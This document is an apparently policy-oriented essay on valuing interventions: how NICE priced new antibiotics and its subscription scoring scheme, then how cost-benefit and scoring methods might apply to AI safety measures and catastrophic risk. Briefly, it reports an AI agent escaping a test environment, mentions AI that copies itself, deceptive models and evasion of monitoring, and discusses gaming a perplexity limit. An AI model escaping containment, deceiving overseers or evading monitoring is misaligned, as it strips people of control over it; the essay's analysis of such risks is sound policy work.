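In the model, patients gained an average of only 0.02 to 0.15 QALYs from access to cefiderocol, equivalent to one to eight weeks in full health. Woods, Kearns and Schmitt (2025), in *Assessing the value of new antimicrobials*, explain that most infections still responded to some older drug, such as colistin, which can damage the kidneys. Cefiderocol's main benefit was therefore that it was safer. Even when it did save a life, the patient was often old and had other serious illnesses.

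The academics then estimated how many patients there would be. They found that 600 or 1,300 people a year in England were eligible, depending on how they classified laboratory samples. The number of resistant infections could also keep growing or level off. Across these possibilities, the total benefit over 20 years ranged from about 900 to 3,600 QALYs.

The committee chose the larger population and continued growth. It also assumed that 20% of patients could not take colistin or a similar drug even as a last resort, because of the danger to their kidneys. With these assumptions, the model estimated about 5,400 QALYs. The 20% figure came from clinicians' judgement, and it alone raised the total by at least half.

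The committee then made two adjustments outside the model. It thought at least twice as many patients would be suitable for the drug, including some with weakened immune systems or burns, so it doubled the benefit to 10,800 QALYs. Doubling the benefit assumes the extra patients would gain as much on average as the original ones, although the academics had started with the groups they expected to benefit most.

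The committee then added 50% for benefits the model had missed or underestimated, which brought the total to 16,200 QALYs. The 50% covered the growth of one type of infection, rising resistance to older drugs, enablement value, diversity value and insurance value. The committee did not divide it up, so the share for insurance value is unknown.

The contract could last up to ten years, so the committee also had to decide how much of the 20-year benefit to assign to that period. It chose at least 60%, because other kinds of drug provide about that share of their benefit in their first ten years on the market:

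16,200 × 0.6 ÷ 10 = 972 QALYs a year

The committee rounded this to a minimum of 970. The next table shows the results of the same calculation for the earlier totals, valued at £20,000 per QALY.

| Stage of the appraisal | QALYs over 20 years | QALYs per contract year | Value per contract year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the committee's assumptions | 5,400 | 324 | £6.5 million |
| After doubling the population | 10,800 | 648 | £13.0 million |
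| After adding 50% | 16,200 | 972 | £19.4 million |

Before the appraisal began, officials had capped each contract at £10 million a year. They based the cap on published estimates of the worldwide reward companies would need to develop a new antibiotic, and on England's share of the drug market. The value passed the cap as soon as the committee doubled the population, so the 50% for insurance and other missing benefits could not have raised the payment. The price limit therefore came from the cost of getting a supplier, and the QALYs were mainly a check that the NHS was not overpaying. At £10 million a year, the NHS would pay about £10,300 per QALY if the committee's final figure is right, but about £31,000 if the unadjusted model is right, well above the £20,000 at which NICE valued the benefit.

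A government could use the same check to decide whether to pay a company to keep an emergency team ready for serious AI incidents. Paying per incident would give the team nothing in a safe year, so an annual fee makes more sense. The government could estimate what a good team costs and then judge whether the benefit is plausibly larger, which is easier than estimating the benefit exactly.

The other antibiotic's estimate rose in a similar way, from 3,700 to 8,800 QALYs. Woods and colleagues, who worked on the model, doubt that the committee's adjustments were rigorous. They point out that the model already included some of the benefits the committee discussed. Avoided dialysis, which the committee mentioned under enablement, is probably one of them, because the model covered the effects of kidney damage. They also argue that a subjective adjustment gives companies little idea of what the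 NHS will reward in future. Workshop participants were more sympathetic to the committee, and ignoring the missing benefits would in effect have valued them at zero.

### Pricing a disaster with four guesses

The academics also modelled a disaster in which a new strain of bacteria emerges that only cefiderocol can treat. They had no evidence on how likely this was or how bad it would be, so they used figures suggested by one committee member, a specialist in infectious disease:

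- a 1% probability that the strain emerges
- ten years until it does
- 25 people infected in the first year
- 20% more infections each year after that

The same person supplied the ranges for testing other values. The academics presented results for each site of infection separately because they didn't know how many patients would have infections at each site. The committee found the analysis highly uncertain and not entirely relevant to the patients it was considering.

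By a rough calculation, such a disaster adds little to the average. If infections start at 25 a year and grow by 20% annually, about 650 people are infected over the ten years left in the model. If the disaster has a 1% probability, the expected number of infections is 6.5. If cefiderocol gave each patient 10 QALYs, which is generous for people who are often old and ill, the expected benefit would be 65 QALYs, or about 1% of the model's main estimate. The next table changes one input at a time, still assuming 10 QALYs per patient and no discounting.

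| Change to the scenario | People infected if it happens | Expected benefit in QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 650 | 65 |
| 10% probability | 650 | 650 |
| Infections grow by 50% a year | 2,800 | 280 |
| Infections double every year | 25,600 | 2,560 |
| The model runs for ten more years | 4,700 | 470 |

The growth rate can matter more than the probability. At 20% a year, there would be about 130 infections in the scenario's tenth year, a serious problem for some hospitals but not a national catastrophe. If infections doubled every year, protecting against the same 1% chance would be worth almost half as much as all the benefits in the main model. An appraiser valuing a plan to stop an AI system that copies itself would need the same four inputs, but the growth rate would be even harder to estimate because software can spread to thousands of computers in a day.

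These figures are all averages, but people who buy insurance usually pay more than their average loss. The committee agreed that a risk-averse view was probably more appropriate for insurance value, but acknowledged that it "had no basis to determine the additional value" the NHS would pay to avoid an untreatable infection. If only a tenth of its 50% adjustment was for insurance, that would be 540 QALYs, about eight times the expected benefit in the rough calculation. The appraisal provides no way to judge whether that is too much or too little.

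### Seventeen criteria and four payments

NICE concluded that it could not do this for every new antibiotic. The two appraisals had needed a large academic team, and better methods would have taken years of research. The NHS also wanted an approach that countries with smaller HTA bodies could copy, because England's payments alone would not persuade companies to develop new drugs. After a consultation in 2023, NHS England opened the first tender under a points system in August 2024, according to NICE's *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK*.

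The rules are in NICE's *UK Antimicrobial Products Subscription Model*. A panel of experts rates each drug from 0 to 100 on 17 criteria, which fall into three groups:

| Group | Share of the total score | Examples of what earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and unmet need | 45% | Works against priority bacteria; does at least as well as current treatment in a trial |
| Benefit to the health system | 30% | Few serious side effects; simple storage; shorter hospital stays |
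| Pharmacological benefit | 25% | New chemical class; slow development of resistance; little harm to gut bacteria |

Clinical experts set the weights by swing weighting, in which people judge how much it would matter to move from the worst level to the best on each criterion. The largest weight, 12.2%, is for activity against bacteria on the World Health Organization's priority list.

Most of the scoring rules are very specific. A randomised trial in which the drug does better than current treatment earns 100 points for clinical effectiveness, while a trial that shows only that it is no worse earns 50. A drug that patients take once a day gets 95 points for dose frequency, and one they take four times a day gets none. The total score then determines the payment:

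| Share of the maximum score | Annual payment in England |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | £20 million |
| 70–79% | £15 million |
| 60–69% | £10 million |
| 50–59% | £5 million |
| Below 50% | No contract |

A drug gets credit for insurance value by working against the most threatening bacteria and types of resistance, rather than through a separate criterion. Nobody therefore has to state the probability of a disaster or how many people it would affect.

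The process is less open than an ordinary NICE appraisal. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* explains that the panel meets in private, with no outside consultation on its recommendations. The health authorities intend to publish the scores and the reasons for them, but only after awarding a contract. Contracts last three years at first and can be extended to 15. A drug can move to a different payment band if its value changes.

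Contracts from the first tender have an annual budget of £100 million, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. The National Audit Office puts the cost of the scheme at £1.9 billion over 16 years and wants the NHS to track the results carefully.

NHS England originally planned for the contracts to begin on 1 April 2026. In December 2026, the government announced that they would start in 2027 (Marshall, 2026, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*). So only the two pilot subscription contracts have taken effect, in July 2022, and the NHS has not yet paid for a drug based on its points.

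### What the points leave out

The new system is an example of multi-criteria scoring, which means rating an option on several criteria and combining the points by fixed weights:

total score = (weight 1 × rating 1) + (weight 2 × rating 2) + …

The score isn't directly linked to opportunity cost. At £20,000 per QALY, a contract for £20 million a year displaces 1,000 QALYs of other care each year, so the drug has to produce at least that many to be worth the money. The estimate for cefiderocol was 324 QALYs a year before the committee's adjustments and 970 after all of them. A score of 80 doesn't show whether a drug would produce 1,000 QALYs a year. The number of patients affects the score only indirectly, for instance through lists of the bacteria that most need new treatments. Woods and colleagues also object that many criteria give points for novelty or unmet need, neither of which clearly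 corresponds to better health.

Criteria can also overlap, so a drug can earn points more than once for partly the same benefit. For example, a drug that works against common gut bacteria called Enterobacterales when they resist carbapenems can earn points for treating a priority infection, for overcoming an important type of resistance and for meeting a British need. Workshop participants had already warned that insurance and diversity value overlap, so the problem predates the points system, but fixed weights make it easy to overlook.

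The bands can create large differences in payment between similar drugs. A drug with 79 points gets £15 million a year and one with 80 gets £20 million. Over 15 years, that point would be worth £75 million, and two reasonable experts could easily disagree by more than a point.

There is still a good case for scoring. It is quick, companies can see years in advance what the NHS will reward, and critics can challenge a particular rating without understanding a complicated model. The 2022 appraisal also relied heavily on judgement, since the committee tripled the model's result based on expert opinion. If a detailed model needs an adjustment that large, its extra precision may not be worth much.

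Woods and colleagues reply that points don't reduce the underlying uncertainty. They propose a simple standard model in which experts estimate a few important quantities, such as the number of patients and how much better the new drug is for each one. This would take far less work than the original appraisals and still give a result in QALYs. The model seems the better choice when the money has a clear alternative use, because the NHS can compare the result with the health it gives up.

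### Scoring AI safety measures

An AI version could take some criteria directly from the antibiotic scheme. One is cross-resistance, or whether bacteria that survive existing drugs also survive the new one. A developer could collect 1,000 attacks that got past its current filter and count how many a new filter stops. A safeguard would then score higher for adding protection than for duplicating what the company already has. Other obvious criteria would be severity of harm, quality of evidence and ease of adoption.

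Suppose a funder uses these four to compare a filter for dangerous answers with a system that can shut down all of a company's AI agents in an emergency. The ratings and weights are invented.

| Criterion | Filter | Emergency shutdown | Weights that favour evidence | Weights that favour severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm it addresses | 50 | 100 | 20% | 40% |
| Evidence that it works | 80 | 30 | 40% | 20% |
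| Difference from existing safeguards | 20 | 90 | 10% | 30% |
| Ease of adoption | 90 | 40 | 30% | 10% |

The filter scores 71 and the shutdown system 53 with the weights that favour evidence, but the filter scores 51 and the shutdown system 77 with the weights that favour severity. On the NHS's payment scale, the first set of weights would give the filter £15 million and the shutdown system £5 million, and the second would reverse those amounts. The funder would therefore make most of the decision when it chose the weights. Swing weighting could make that choice more careful, but experts who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is would probably still choose very different weights.

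Adding points also misrepresents how a safety measure produces its benefit. The expected benefit is the probability of the disaster multiplied by its size and by the share of the harm that the measure prevents, so if any of these is zero, the benefit is zero. If the shutdown system doesn't work, it prevents no harm, however terrible the disaster. Yet if its rating for evidence fell from 30 to 0, its score under the weights that favour severity would fall only from 77 to 71, and its payment would stay the same. A funder that uses points should therefore set a minimum standard for effectiveness that high ratings on other criteria can't offset.

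The antibiotic scheme's rules on evidence would also be worth copying. For two of the criteria, the UK Health Security Agency tests the drug on up to 430 samples of bacteria from British patients. A company that hasn't commissioned these tests gets zero points on both criteria, and one whose results are late gets 50 until they arrive. For AI, a public laboratory could keep a collection of attacks and run them against every safeguard submitted for funding. It would need to keep the attacks secret and replace them regularly.

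Scoring would probably work best as a first stage. A funder with 200 proposals can't model each one, but it could score them all in a few weeks and then estimate the costs and benefits of the 20 that score highest. It should also examine a few with low scores, in case one is a cheap measure that does one important thing very well but scored low because of the weights.

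## Why catastrophic harms break the calculation

If the emergency shutdown system is one of the 20 proposals that get a full estimate, the funder will have to value preventing a catastrophic harm, meaning one large enough to change a whole economy or threaten a large share of humanity. NICE's arithmetic works because a new drug has little effect on the economy as a whole, a few extreme outcomes rarely dominate the average, each patient's risk is separate from everyone else's, and a trial or model gives a rough estimate of how much the drug changes that risk. An AI catastrophe may meet none of these conditions, though some of the problems this creates for the calculation are much easier to fix than others.

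### Two disasters, each worth preventing

Cost-benefit analysis normally approves any project whose benefit exceeds its cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show with a small example that this rule can fail for very large projects. A society consumes 1 unit today and expects to consume 1 unit at a later date. Two catastrophes will certainly happen before then unless the society prevents them, and each halves later consumption. If it does nothing, later consumption falls to 0.25. Preventing a catastrophe costs a fixed share of consumption in both periods. Welfare depends on consumption as follows:

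welfare = −(1 ÷ consumption today) − (1 ÷ consumption later)

Under this formula, each further loss lowers welfare more than the one before. A fall from 1 to 0.5 lowers it by 1, and a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers it by 2.

Doing nothing gives a welfare of −1 − 4 = −5. If the society gives up 40% of its consumption to prevent one catastrophe, it consumes 0.6 today and 0.3 later, which also gives −5, so 40% is the most it would pay. It would pay at most 60% to prevent both, which leaves 0.4 in each period. This is less than twice 40% because a society that has already given up 40% can less easily spare another 40%.

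Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35%:

| Action | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

An appraiser who considered each catastrophe separately would find that preventing it has a benefit of 40% and a cost of 35%, and would approve both projects, but the society does best by preventing only one.

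Ranking the projects by benefit-cost ratio doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one catastrophe still halves consumption and costs 35% to prevent, while the other destroys three-quarters of consumption and costs 58% to prevent. The society would pay up to 44% to prevent the smaller one, a ratio of 1.27, and up to 67% to prevent the larger one, a ratio of 1.15.

| Action | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −9 |
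| Prevent the smaller | −7.69 |
| Prevent the larger | −7.14 |
| Prevent both | −7.33 |

A government that followed the ranking would prevent the smaller catastrophe first, then find that preventing the larger one as well improved matters, and so prevent both. It should have prevented only the larger one, even though that one has the worse ratio. Starting with the most serious danger can also go wrong. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes where the first is the best one to prevent alone, but the best plan is to prevent only the other two.

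The value of preventing one catastrophe also depends on which others might happen. If the original example had only one catastrophe, the society would pay 33% to prevent it instead of 40%. The second catastrophe raises the figure because it would leave people poorer, so they would have more need of what the first would destroy. Jones's estimate considers AI alone, so it leaves out this effect. The risks of pandemics and nuclear war could make AI safety worth more, even though paying to prevent them leaves less money for it.

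The ordinary rule is reliable for small projects. If each catastrophe in the original example destroyed 1% of consumption instead of half, the society would pay about 0.505% to prevent one and 1.005% to prevent both, almost exactly twice as much. If the costs shrank in proportion, it should prevent both. An earlier version, Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2014), makes the same point about the case with three catastrophes, which are all worth preventing once costs and benefits are small enough.

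Most AI safety measures easily pass this test. The second version of Anthropic's classifiers cost $20 million a year in the earlier example, less than a millionth of American GDP. The rule is unreliable for a worldwide pause in AI development, or for a programme that costs 15.8% of GDP, the baseline result in Jones's model. It can also fail for thousands of small measures that are expensive together. A government planning on that scale would have to compare whole packages of measures, much as a funder has to appraise two overlapping filters together.

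### When the worst case decides the average

An average loss includes every possible disaster, weighted by its probability. The most extreme disasters usually add little to the average because they are so unlikely. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) proved that, under certain assumptions, these disasters can add so much that the average has no upper limit, a result known as the dismal theorem.

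Weitzman (2011) explains the idea as a race between falling probabilities and rising damages. In the simplified version in the next table, there is a 1% chance that consumption will fall to a tenth of its present level, and smaller chances that it will fall to a hundredth, a thousandth and so on. Welfare follows the formula in the previous example, and one unit of loss is the harm from halving everyone's consumption once.

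| Worst case in the calculation | Average loss if each step is 100 times less likely | If each step is 10 times less likely | If each step is half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of present consumption | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| A hundredth | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| A thousandth | 0.10 | 0.29 | 3.1 |
| A millionth | 0.10 | 0.59 | 391 |

In the first column of results, the probabilities fall so fast that the worst cases barely affect the average. In the last column, damage rises faster than the probabilities fall, so the average grows with every case the analyst adds. A distribution whose probabilities fall this slowly has a fat tail.

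Fat tails can come from ignorance as well as from the danger itself. Suppose an engineer has 20 years of records of a river's floods. Even if the floods follow a bell curve, the engineer doesn't know exactly how wide it is, and has to allow for the chance that it is wider than the records suggest. The engineer's estimate therefore gives extreme floods a higher probability than any single bell curve would. Weitzman's argument relies on this kind of uncertainty about how strongly the climate will respond to greenhouse gases. There are no records of AI catastrophes, so the tail of any estimate will mostly reflect what forecasters don't know.

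The theorem concerns how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one more unit in the future. If people in the future might be extremely poor, that unit could be worth nearly any sacrifice, and almost any measure that guarantees it would pass a cost-benefit analysis.

Nordhaus (2010), another leading climate economist, accepts the mathematics but thinks it applies only under very limited conditions. The uncertain quantity, such as global warming, must have no upper limit, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Both conditions are hard to believe, because a planet can warm only so much and people don't behave as if death were infinitely bad when they cross busy roads to save a minute.

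Any limit on the loss removes the infinity, but the choice of limit can decide the answer. In the last column of the table, setting the limit at a thousandth of present consumption gives an average loss of 3.1, and setting it at a millionth gives 391. Weitzman's own proof includes such a limit, and he concludes that the result grows indefinitely as the limit loosens. He later said he was more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form. His basic warning still holds despite the criticism, because an analyst who doesn't know how bad the worst case is may not know the average either.

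Infinite losses also couldn't guide a choice, because they would appear on both sides. Releasing an AI system might lead to a catastrophe, but holding it back might mean nobody finds a vaccine in time to stop a terrible pandemic. If both losses were infinite, subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. With finite losses, an appraiser can repeat the calculation for two or three worst cases. If the recommendation stays the same, the committee doesn't need to agree on how bad the worst case is.

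### Valuing lives when everyone may die together

The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, and applying it to large changes gives impossible results. The table describes someone who consumes $56,000 a year and values small cuts in risk at $10 million per life. It assumes that they pay out of one year's consumption and that the formula above describes how much worse off they are when they consume less.

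| Risk of death removed | Value at $10 million per life | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $8,500 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $36,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $53,000 |

At a 1 in 10 risk, the standard figure is almost 19 times what the person would pay, and far more than they could afford. They could pay more with savings or a loan, but the gap would still widen as the risk grew.

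A measure against extinction doesn't necessarily have this problem, which depends on how much the measure reduces risk. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. In that row, the standard figure is too high by less than a fifth, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty about whether the measure works.

Safety measures are harder to price when many people would die at once. Imagine two towns, each with 10,000 people. In the first, each resident faces a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident this year. In the second, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single accident will kill everyone. The expected number of deaths is one in both towns, so if preventing one death is worth $10 million, a safeguard that removed the danger would be worth $10 million in either.

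Studies of wages and smoke alarms measure only the first kind of risk. When people decide how much to pay for their own safety, they can assume that their children, friends and town will survive them. In the second town, the accident would also end the families and the school, and nobody would be left there to rebuild or grieve. Most people would probably pay more to protect the second town, but the standard studies can't show how much more.

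Lashkari raises the same problem on a larger scale by asking, about Jones's model, whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. An appraiser could use the value of a statistical life for the deaths and count the end of a society or of humanity as a separate loss. NICE's committee did something similar when it added 50% to account for an antibiotic's benefits that were left out of its model. A committee on AI would have even less evidence for the size of the addition, so it should publish results with and without the addition.

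### Paying more than the average loss

NICE's antibiotic committee had no basis for deciding how much a risk-averse NHS should pay, above the average loss, to avoid a disaster. The economists Darius Lakdawalla and Charles Phelps have developed a version of HTA, called generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness, that could provide one. It drops the assumption that an improvement in health is equally valuable however healthy the person was before.

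Suppose the value of a health state rises with the square root of its utility. An improvement from 0.2 to 0.3 then adds about 0.10 to its value, while one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 0.05. The method therefore gives more weight to very ill patients and to treatments that prevent the worst outcomes. It also adjusts for uncertainty in a treatment's results. A treatment that leaves half its patients at 0.5 and half at 0.9 is worth the same as one that leaves everyone at about 0.685, slightly less than the first treatment's average of 0.7.

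The same reasoning applies to the consumption of a whole society. The next table shows how much consumption a society would give up to remove a 1% chance of a disaster, at three levels of risk aversion. "Low" means each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, "medium" follows Martin and Pindyck's formula, and "high" is one step more risk-averse.

| | Disaster destroys half of consumption | Destroys 90% | Destroys 99% |
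|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.99% |
| Low risk aversion | 0.7% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Medium risk aversion | 1.0% | 8.3% | 50% |
| High risk aversion | 1.5% | 29% | 90% |

A disaster that halves consumption would be worse than any recession. For a loss of that size, the three assumptions give results between 0.7% and 1.5%, a range that a government could use to make a decision. For a disaster that destroys 99% of consumption, the results range from 4.5% to 90%. Economists estimate risk aversion from people's investments, insurance and choices about work, and those studies contain almost no information about losses on that scale. Lakdawalla and Phelps's approach therefore seems useful for serious but survivable harms, such as an AI failure that shuts down a country's banks for a month, and much less useful for the collapse of civilisation.

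### People who live later

At NICE's discount rate of 3.5%, preventing 1,000 deaths a century from now counts the same as preventing 32 today, and at the 7% that Shulman and Thornley used, the same as preventing about one. Few drugs have effects that last so long, so HTA bodies rarely have to defend such numbers.

Appraisers discount future benefits partly because people in the future will probably be richer and need an extra pound less. But a measure that prevents an economic catastrophe helps people who would otherwise be poor. In Martin and Pindyck's example, someone whose consumption has fallen to a quarter of its original level benefits 16 times as much from a small extra amount as someone still at that level. An appraiser should therefore calculate benefits separately for a future with the catastrophe and one without it, rather than apply the same discount for growth to both.

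Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and how much this adds to the harm depends on the discount rate and on ethical views. There are about 130 million births a year. If that continued for 1,000 years, 130 billion people would be born, about 16 times as many as are alive now. At a discount rate of 3.5%, all future births would count as about 3.7 billion people, less than half of the present population. Some philosophers hold that people who never exist lose nothing, so future births would add nothing to the harm.

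| How the appraiser counts future people | Loss from extinction, compared with the deaths of everyone now alive |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 |
| All future births, discounted at 3.5% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years of births, without discounting | 17 |
| One million years of births, without discounting | about 16,000 |

Evidence about AI can't settle which row is right. A public body could base its main estimate on people already alive, as Shulman and Thornley do, and show the other rows separately. A measure that passes in the first row passes in all of them, so the committee can avoid the philosophical argument. If a measure passes only in the last row, the case for it depends almost entirely on people who may never exist, and the public should know that before paying for it.

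### One guess that outweighs everything else

Even if a committee agreed on how bad extinction would be, it would still have to estimate how much a measure changes the probability of extinction. At $10 million each, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80,000 trillion. The foundation's £10 million, or about $13 million, would be well spent if it lowered the chance of extinction by only 1 in 6 billion. The next table compares how much the guess about probability and the other inputs affect the result.

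| Input | Range | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million to $16.5 million | 2.4 |
| Discount rate, for a benefit in ten years | 0% to 7% | 2 |
| Deaths in the catastrophe | 5 billion to 8 billion | 1.6 |
| Change in the probability | 1 in a trillion to 1 in a million | 1,000,000 |

The first three inputs together can change the result by a factor of about 7.5, but the last can change it by a factor of a million, and nobody has evidence that would distinguish one end of its range from the other. A ranking of proposals by this method would therefore mostly reflect how optimistic the applicants were. An applicant who knew the formula could also make almost any proposal pass by entering a slightly larger probability that still looked modest.

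Even the direction of the effect can be uncertain. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a research project will lower the risk of extinction by 1 in a billion, and a 40% chance that it will raise the risk by the same amount because its results also help people build more dangerous systems. Its expected benefit is $16 million, slightly more than the grant. If the chances were 55% and 45%, a difference no reviewer could reliably detect, the expected benefit would be $8 million and the foundation should refuse.

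A funder might decide to ignore any change in probability below, say, 1 in 100,000. That would stop the worst abuses, but it would also exclude useful small projects. The funder would refuse a thousand measures that each lowered the risk by 1 in a million, even though together they would lower it by about 1 in 1,000.

Checking each claim against a total makes more sense. Suppose that spending could remove half of a 1% risk, as in Jones's baseline, and that $10 billion would be enough to do it. An average $13 million project would then lower the risk by about 1 in 150,000. An applicant who claimed an effect a hundred times larger would have to explain why the project was so much better than average. If 200 applicants each claimed to remove 0.1 percentage points, their claims would add up to 20 percentage points, which is 20 times the whole risk. These checks limit exaggeration but don't show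 which claims are true, so the foundation would still do better to compare its two proposals on a step it can measure, such as how often each would catch a deceptive model.

### Rules that avoid setting a price

Some safety rules require less precision. In Britain, employers and operators of dangerous plants must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, a test that goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal miner's death. An operator must pay for a safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let the operator refuse any measure whose cost was higher than its benefit.

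Suppose a safeguard costs £5 million and prevents one expected death, which the regulator values at £2 million. The safeguard would fail a simple comparison of cost and benefit. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the operator has to pay up to £6 million, so it must install the safeguard. If it means more than ten times the benefit, the limit is £20 million. The multiple is not fixed in law, but every decision implies one. The test is a useful model for AI developers because it puts the burden of proof on the party that creates the risk. It is less useful for extinction, because the limit can't be calculated when the benefit is unknown.

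British safety law also relies heavily on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Engineers must identify the hazards and set an acceptable level of risk before arguing that the system meets it. Someone therefore still has to decide how much safety is worth paying for, although the only sign of that decision in the safety case may be the word "acceptably".

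Maximin is a stricter rule that selects the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. It needs no probabilities. In the earlier example, releasing the system brought a gain of 10 if the safeguards held and a loss of 30 if they failed, while holding it back was worth 0. Under maximin, the system is held back, even if the chance of failure is one in a billion, so in effect the rule sets no limit on what should be given up to avoid the worst case. It also can't decide between the options if both could end in extinction, for instance if holding the system back could allow a pandemic that it would have prevented.

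A milder version, like the ambiguity aversion that Lashkari raised, uses the worst plausible probability of failure. If the regulator thinks that probability is between 5% and 20%, release is worth at least 2, as before, and the rule allows it. If the range goes up to 30%, release could be worth −2 and the rule forbids it, so the decision depends on who sets the top of the range.

### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's reply

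Several AI companies already have capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a broader limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI has not proposed a level for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking it.

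Its suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested earlier in November that companies stop at a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

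Comparing companies by perplexity would require adjusting for how their models split text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. If one model gives a word a probability of one in eight as a single token, its perplexity is 8. If another splits the same word into three tokens and gives each a probability of one in two, its perplexity is 2, though both predict the word equally well. Researchers can correct for this difference, so it is probably the easiest problem to solve.

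Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but identified three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and get feedback. Some older OpenAI models show the size of the gap, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*:

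| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but might still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but could struggle to tell whether a subtler change in training was honest research or an attempt to avoid the limit.

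The third drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI behaving in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. In HTA terms, perplexity is a surrogate outcome, and the companies under the limit would have much control over how it relates to danger. Kaplan also wants to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

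A weak limit could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight models and estimated that those with the same perplexity still improve by 6.9 points a year on a capability index, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would cut the speed of progress by about half at most, though the remaining speed could be anywhere from 35% to 75% of the uncapped speed. Companies might progress faster than that once reinforcement learning was the only way left to improve their models.

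Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, support the proposal despite its weaknesses. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the slowdown and could use them all at once if the limit ended or loosened, or if somebody broke it. A thief or a rival could also get hold of the methods. They would prefer a limit that also covered research on training methods.

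### The price inside a limit

A limit has practical advantages over a price. Competitors know in advance what they may do, and nobody has to recalculate a tiny probability for every release. A limit also prevents risk from slowly accumulating as each company compares its new model with the last one. Economists generally prefer limits when harm rises steeply beyond some point but the cost of staying below it doesn't, which may be true of AI that is beginning to escape human control.

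But anyone who sets a limit still trades safety against other benefits. OpenAI says that, after an agent escaped a test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". It evidently judged that the extra safety was worth at least that much, but without a figure for the cost, outsiders can't tell how much it was willing to give up. Gan's risk ceiling reflects a similar judgement, since a lower ceiling would protect more people but cost customers more.

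An appraiser can often work out a range for the hidden price by looking at the limits a regulator rejected. The figures here are invented:

| Limit on AI capability | Benefits that people give up | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1.00% |
| Loose | $200 billion | 0.90% |
| Strict | $500 billion | 0.85% |

If the regulator chooses the loose limit, it pays $200 billion to remove 0.1 percentage points of risk, so it values a percentage point at $2 trillion or more. By rejecting the strict limit, it refuses to pay another $300 billion to remove a further 0.05 points, so it values a point at less than $6 trillion. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, a percentage point equals 10 million expected deaths. The regulator has therefore priced each death at between $200,000 and $600,000.

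An American road safety agency would pay about $10 million to prevent a death. At that price, the extra 0.05 points would be worth $5 trillion, and the regulator should have chosen the strict limit. It may have had a good reason not to if it believed that the limit would remove only a hundredth as much extra risk, because the benefit would then be $50 billion, much less than the cost. A regulator that published the calculation would have to state whether it valued these lives less than those of road users or thought the risk estimates were far too high.

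## Harms spread thinly, and who bears them

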